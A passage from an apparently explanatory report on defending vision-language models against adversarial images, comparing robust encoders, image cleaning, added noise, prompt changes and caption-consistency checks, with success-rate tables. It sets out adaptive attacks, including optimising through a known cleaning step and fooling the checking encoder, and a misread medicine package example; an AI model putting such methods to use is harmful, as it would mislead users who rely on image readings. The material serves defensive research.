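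The zeros for Robust-LLaVA-G are encouraging, but they cover only 25 photographs, and none of the three target texts describes a scene. Neither study tried to make a robust model describe a chosen target image, for example by aligning all its visual tokens as TokRA does. How well these encoders resist attacks that aim for a believable false description is therefore still unknown.

### What robustness costs

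Malik and colleagues call the loss in caption quality on clean images from adversarial training minimal, reporting that average CIDEr over two datasets fell from 96.1 to 92.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L. However, the separate scores they list for the trained model, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8. If those scores are correct, the drop was about 7 points, not 4.

Robust encoders are also worse at reading text in images, which is a drawback for any assistant that has to read the name on a medicine package. On TextVQA, which tests this skill, accuracy on clean images was 42.9% with CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE.

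FARE can also cause the kind of errors it is meant to prevent. The POPE test measures how well a model can tell whether particular objects are present in unaltered photographs, and the score falls when the model overlooks objects or reports ones that aren't there. LLaVA scored 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L. Adversarially training the model raised the last score to 84.8. According to *Robust-LLaVA*, the caption scores of FARE and Sim-CLIP also fell by more than half on images with artificial snow, fog or blur.

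One way to try to avoid these drawbacks is to use CLIP and a robust encoder side by side. *Robust-LLaVA* tested this combination with a single white-box attack. On clean images, the two encoders together scored 125.9, almost as much as CLIP alone. Under the attack at 4/255, they scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone and 12.4 for CLIP alone. The language model receives features from both encoders, so an attacker only has to corrupt CLIP's.

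### Cleaning the image first

Input cleaning needs no retraining and works with any VLM. The simplest methods compress the image, smooth it or reduce the number of colours. For example, 4-bit colour leaves 16 levels per colour channel, spaced 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value of 120 then rounds to 119. An attack that raises the value by 4 has no effect, because 124 also rounds to 119, but one that raises it by 16 still changes the result, because 136 is itself a level.

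Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on images from three attacks, their own IAU-FOA and two rivals, all with a budget of 16/255. The table gives each attack's mean success rate on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model. Total-variation minimisation smooths an image but tries to preserve its edges. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to remove perturbations.

| Cleaning method | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
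|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| 4-bit colour | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

No method brought IAU-FOA's success rate below 58%. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did about as well as the two trained networks. JPEG compression, which many websites apply anyway, made little difference. These rates only measure similarity to the target, so a failed attack doesn't mean that the model described the source correctly. Jia and colleagues don't report how the cleaning affected descriptions of unaltered images.

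Diffusion models can clean images more thoroughly. DiffPure adds random noise to the submitted image and then removes it with a diffusion model. If the clean signal keeps a weight of ᾱ = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 comes to about 0.06, while the added noise has a typical size of 0.32, about five times as large. The noise hides most of the perturbation, so the diffusion model fills in what a natural picture would contain.

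DiffPure works well against ordinary perturbations. When Xia and colleagues tested it on BLIP-2 against the 2023 feature-alignment attack by Zhao and colleagues, it cut the attack's success rate from 87.9% to 26.1%. It was much less effective against AGD, Xia and colleagues' own attack, which creates the adversarial image with a diffusion model.

| Cleaning method | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
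|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 41.8% |
| JPEG | 92.1% | 87.6% | 82.4% | 36.1% |
| SOAP | 91.3% | 88.5% | 76.8% | 36.3% |
| DiffPure | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% | 31.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 72.6% | 51.2% | 50.8% | 21.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 57.5% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 21.6% |

Xia and colleagues explain that AGD spreads the target's features over both coarse and fine detail, so smoothing removes less of them. The JPEG results fit this explanation. But random resizing and padding, which mainly changes the picture's size and position, was one of the two most effective defences on every model. AGD's weakness may therefore be its dependence on exact alignment with the encoder's grid of patches.

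The defences also worked better on LLaVA-1.5 than the 21% suggests. Three weak attacks scored 16% to 18% on this model without any defence, and the attack by Zhao and colleagues fell to the same level under three of the five defences. An image with no adversarial effect would probably score about the same, so MimicDiffusion and random resizing left AGD only slightly above this baseline. On BLIP-2, the baseline is about 25%, and AGD stayed far above it.

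Neither team describes adapting its attack to a particular cleaning method. AGD's design is meant to survive smoothing in general, and IAU-FOA optimises over changes in brightness and colour. An attacker who knows the cleaning method C can include it in the optimisation:

minimise over δ: loss( C(I + δ), Iₜ )

If C is random, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws. If C involves rounding, as JPEG does, the attacker needs an approximation of C with usable gradients. The success rates in both tables are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate what an informed attacker could achieve.

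### Adding noise or changing the prompt

Malik and colleagues tested a simpler defence, adding random noise to each image before the VLM processes it. On LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on clean images. They attribute this to noise disrupting the precise pattern that an adversarial image depends on, while barely changing a clean image's features. As noise increased, the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and the clean image rose from 0.53 to 0.71, still well below the roughly 0.95 of their robust model, where noise made almost no difference.

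The attacker in this test was partly adaptive. They knew that the defender would add noise n and maximised the average loss over several noisy copies:

maximise over δ: (1/K) Σₖ L(x + δ + nₖ)

The defence held against this attacker, who had the model's weights and gradients but did not know what noise the defender would draw. Malik and colleagues state that the result does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. They measured the accuracy of captions and answers, but not whether noise stops a model from reporting a target chosen by the attacker. Attacks such as M-Attack, which optimises over random crops, might withstand noise better.

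Changing the prompt helps much less. *Robust-LLaVA* compared prompts that warn of a possible attack with prompts preceded by random text. The table shows CIDEr on COCO at 8/255.

| Encoder | Original prompt | Warning of a possible attack | Random sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G | 46.6 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

A random sentence helped at least as much as the warning, so the warning probably didn't make the model examine the image more carefully. More likely, the attack was optimised for one prompt, and any change weakened it. If so, changing the prompt would do little against an attack on the encoder alone, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Malik and colleagues found only marginal gains for ordinary CLIP under their stronger attack, and warn that an attacker who knows the new prompt could adapt to it.

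### Checking the caption against the picture

A consistency check tries to detect a false caption after the model has written it. MirrorCheck gives the caption c to an image generator G and compares the resulting picture with the submitted image I′, using the features of an encoder e. It raises an alarm if

cos( e(I′), e(G(c)) ) < τ

where τ is a threshold. Suppose a model describes an altered photograph of a dog as a cat. The generator draws a cat. If e still represents the photograph as a dog, the similarity might be 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.6 the check raises an alarm (invented numbers).

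The check fails if the perturbation also misleads e. The encoder then gives the dog photograph cat-like features, the similarity might rise to 0.8, and the check accepts the false caption. This could happen even if the attacker doesn't know about the check. Attacks on commercial models align an image with the target in several public encoders at once, and a defender may well pick a ready-made e that is one of these encoders or similar to one. An attacker who knows e can add it to the surrogates. A detection rate is therefore weak evidence of security unless it was measured against attacks that also tried to fool e.

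A robust encoder would be a better choice for e, since images built on CLIP hardly affected FARE in tests by Malik and colleagues. The defender could then keep ordinary CLIP in the VLM and avoid worse captions on clean images. But an attacker could still optimise against both encoders, and small errors would remain hard to detect. If a caption omits a knife from a kitchen scene, the generator draws a kitchen without a knife, which may still look very similar to the original. An accurate but short caption can also cause a false alarm by leading to a very different picture.

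### Why refusals do not help

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for weapon-making instructions. In authority laundering, an assistant honestly answers a question about an image it has misread. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it. The question about the altered picture of Roaccutane, for example, was ordinary, and the answer would have been correct if the picture had shown Natalben.

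More refusal training cannot solve this, because a model that sees the same features in two images will either answer about both or refuse both. If it refused to answer about the altered image of Roaccutane, it would also refuse to answer about a real package of Natalben. Refusing all questions about medicines in pictures would prevent the false advice, but users would lose the correct advice too.

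A robust encoder, by contrast, can help with both problems because it reduces the influence of the perturbation itself. *Robust-LLaVA* combined 1,200 toxic prompts with images optimised, within a perturbation budget of 128/255, to make the model write abusive text. LLaVA produced 503 toxic replies with CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with Robust-LLaVA-G, although none of the three encoders had been trained specifically against such attacks.

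### Story endings

Nobody appears to have tested these defences on story endings. Malik, Jia, Xia and their respective colleagues tested them on captions, short descriptions and answers to questions. A robust encoder or a cleaned image could block only the part of an attack that works through the image. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded more often through the text than through the image, so an attacker who can edit the story could still use the more effective method.

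A consistency check would need a different design for stories. An image generator cannot reconstruct a shooting range from "We were proud of our hits", so the ending would probably fail the comparison even without an attack. The check would have to test whether the ending contradicts the picture or the earlier sentences, which would require a reliable reading of the picture.
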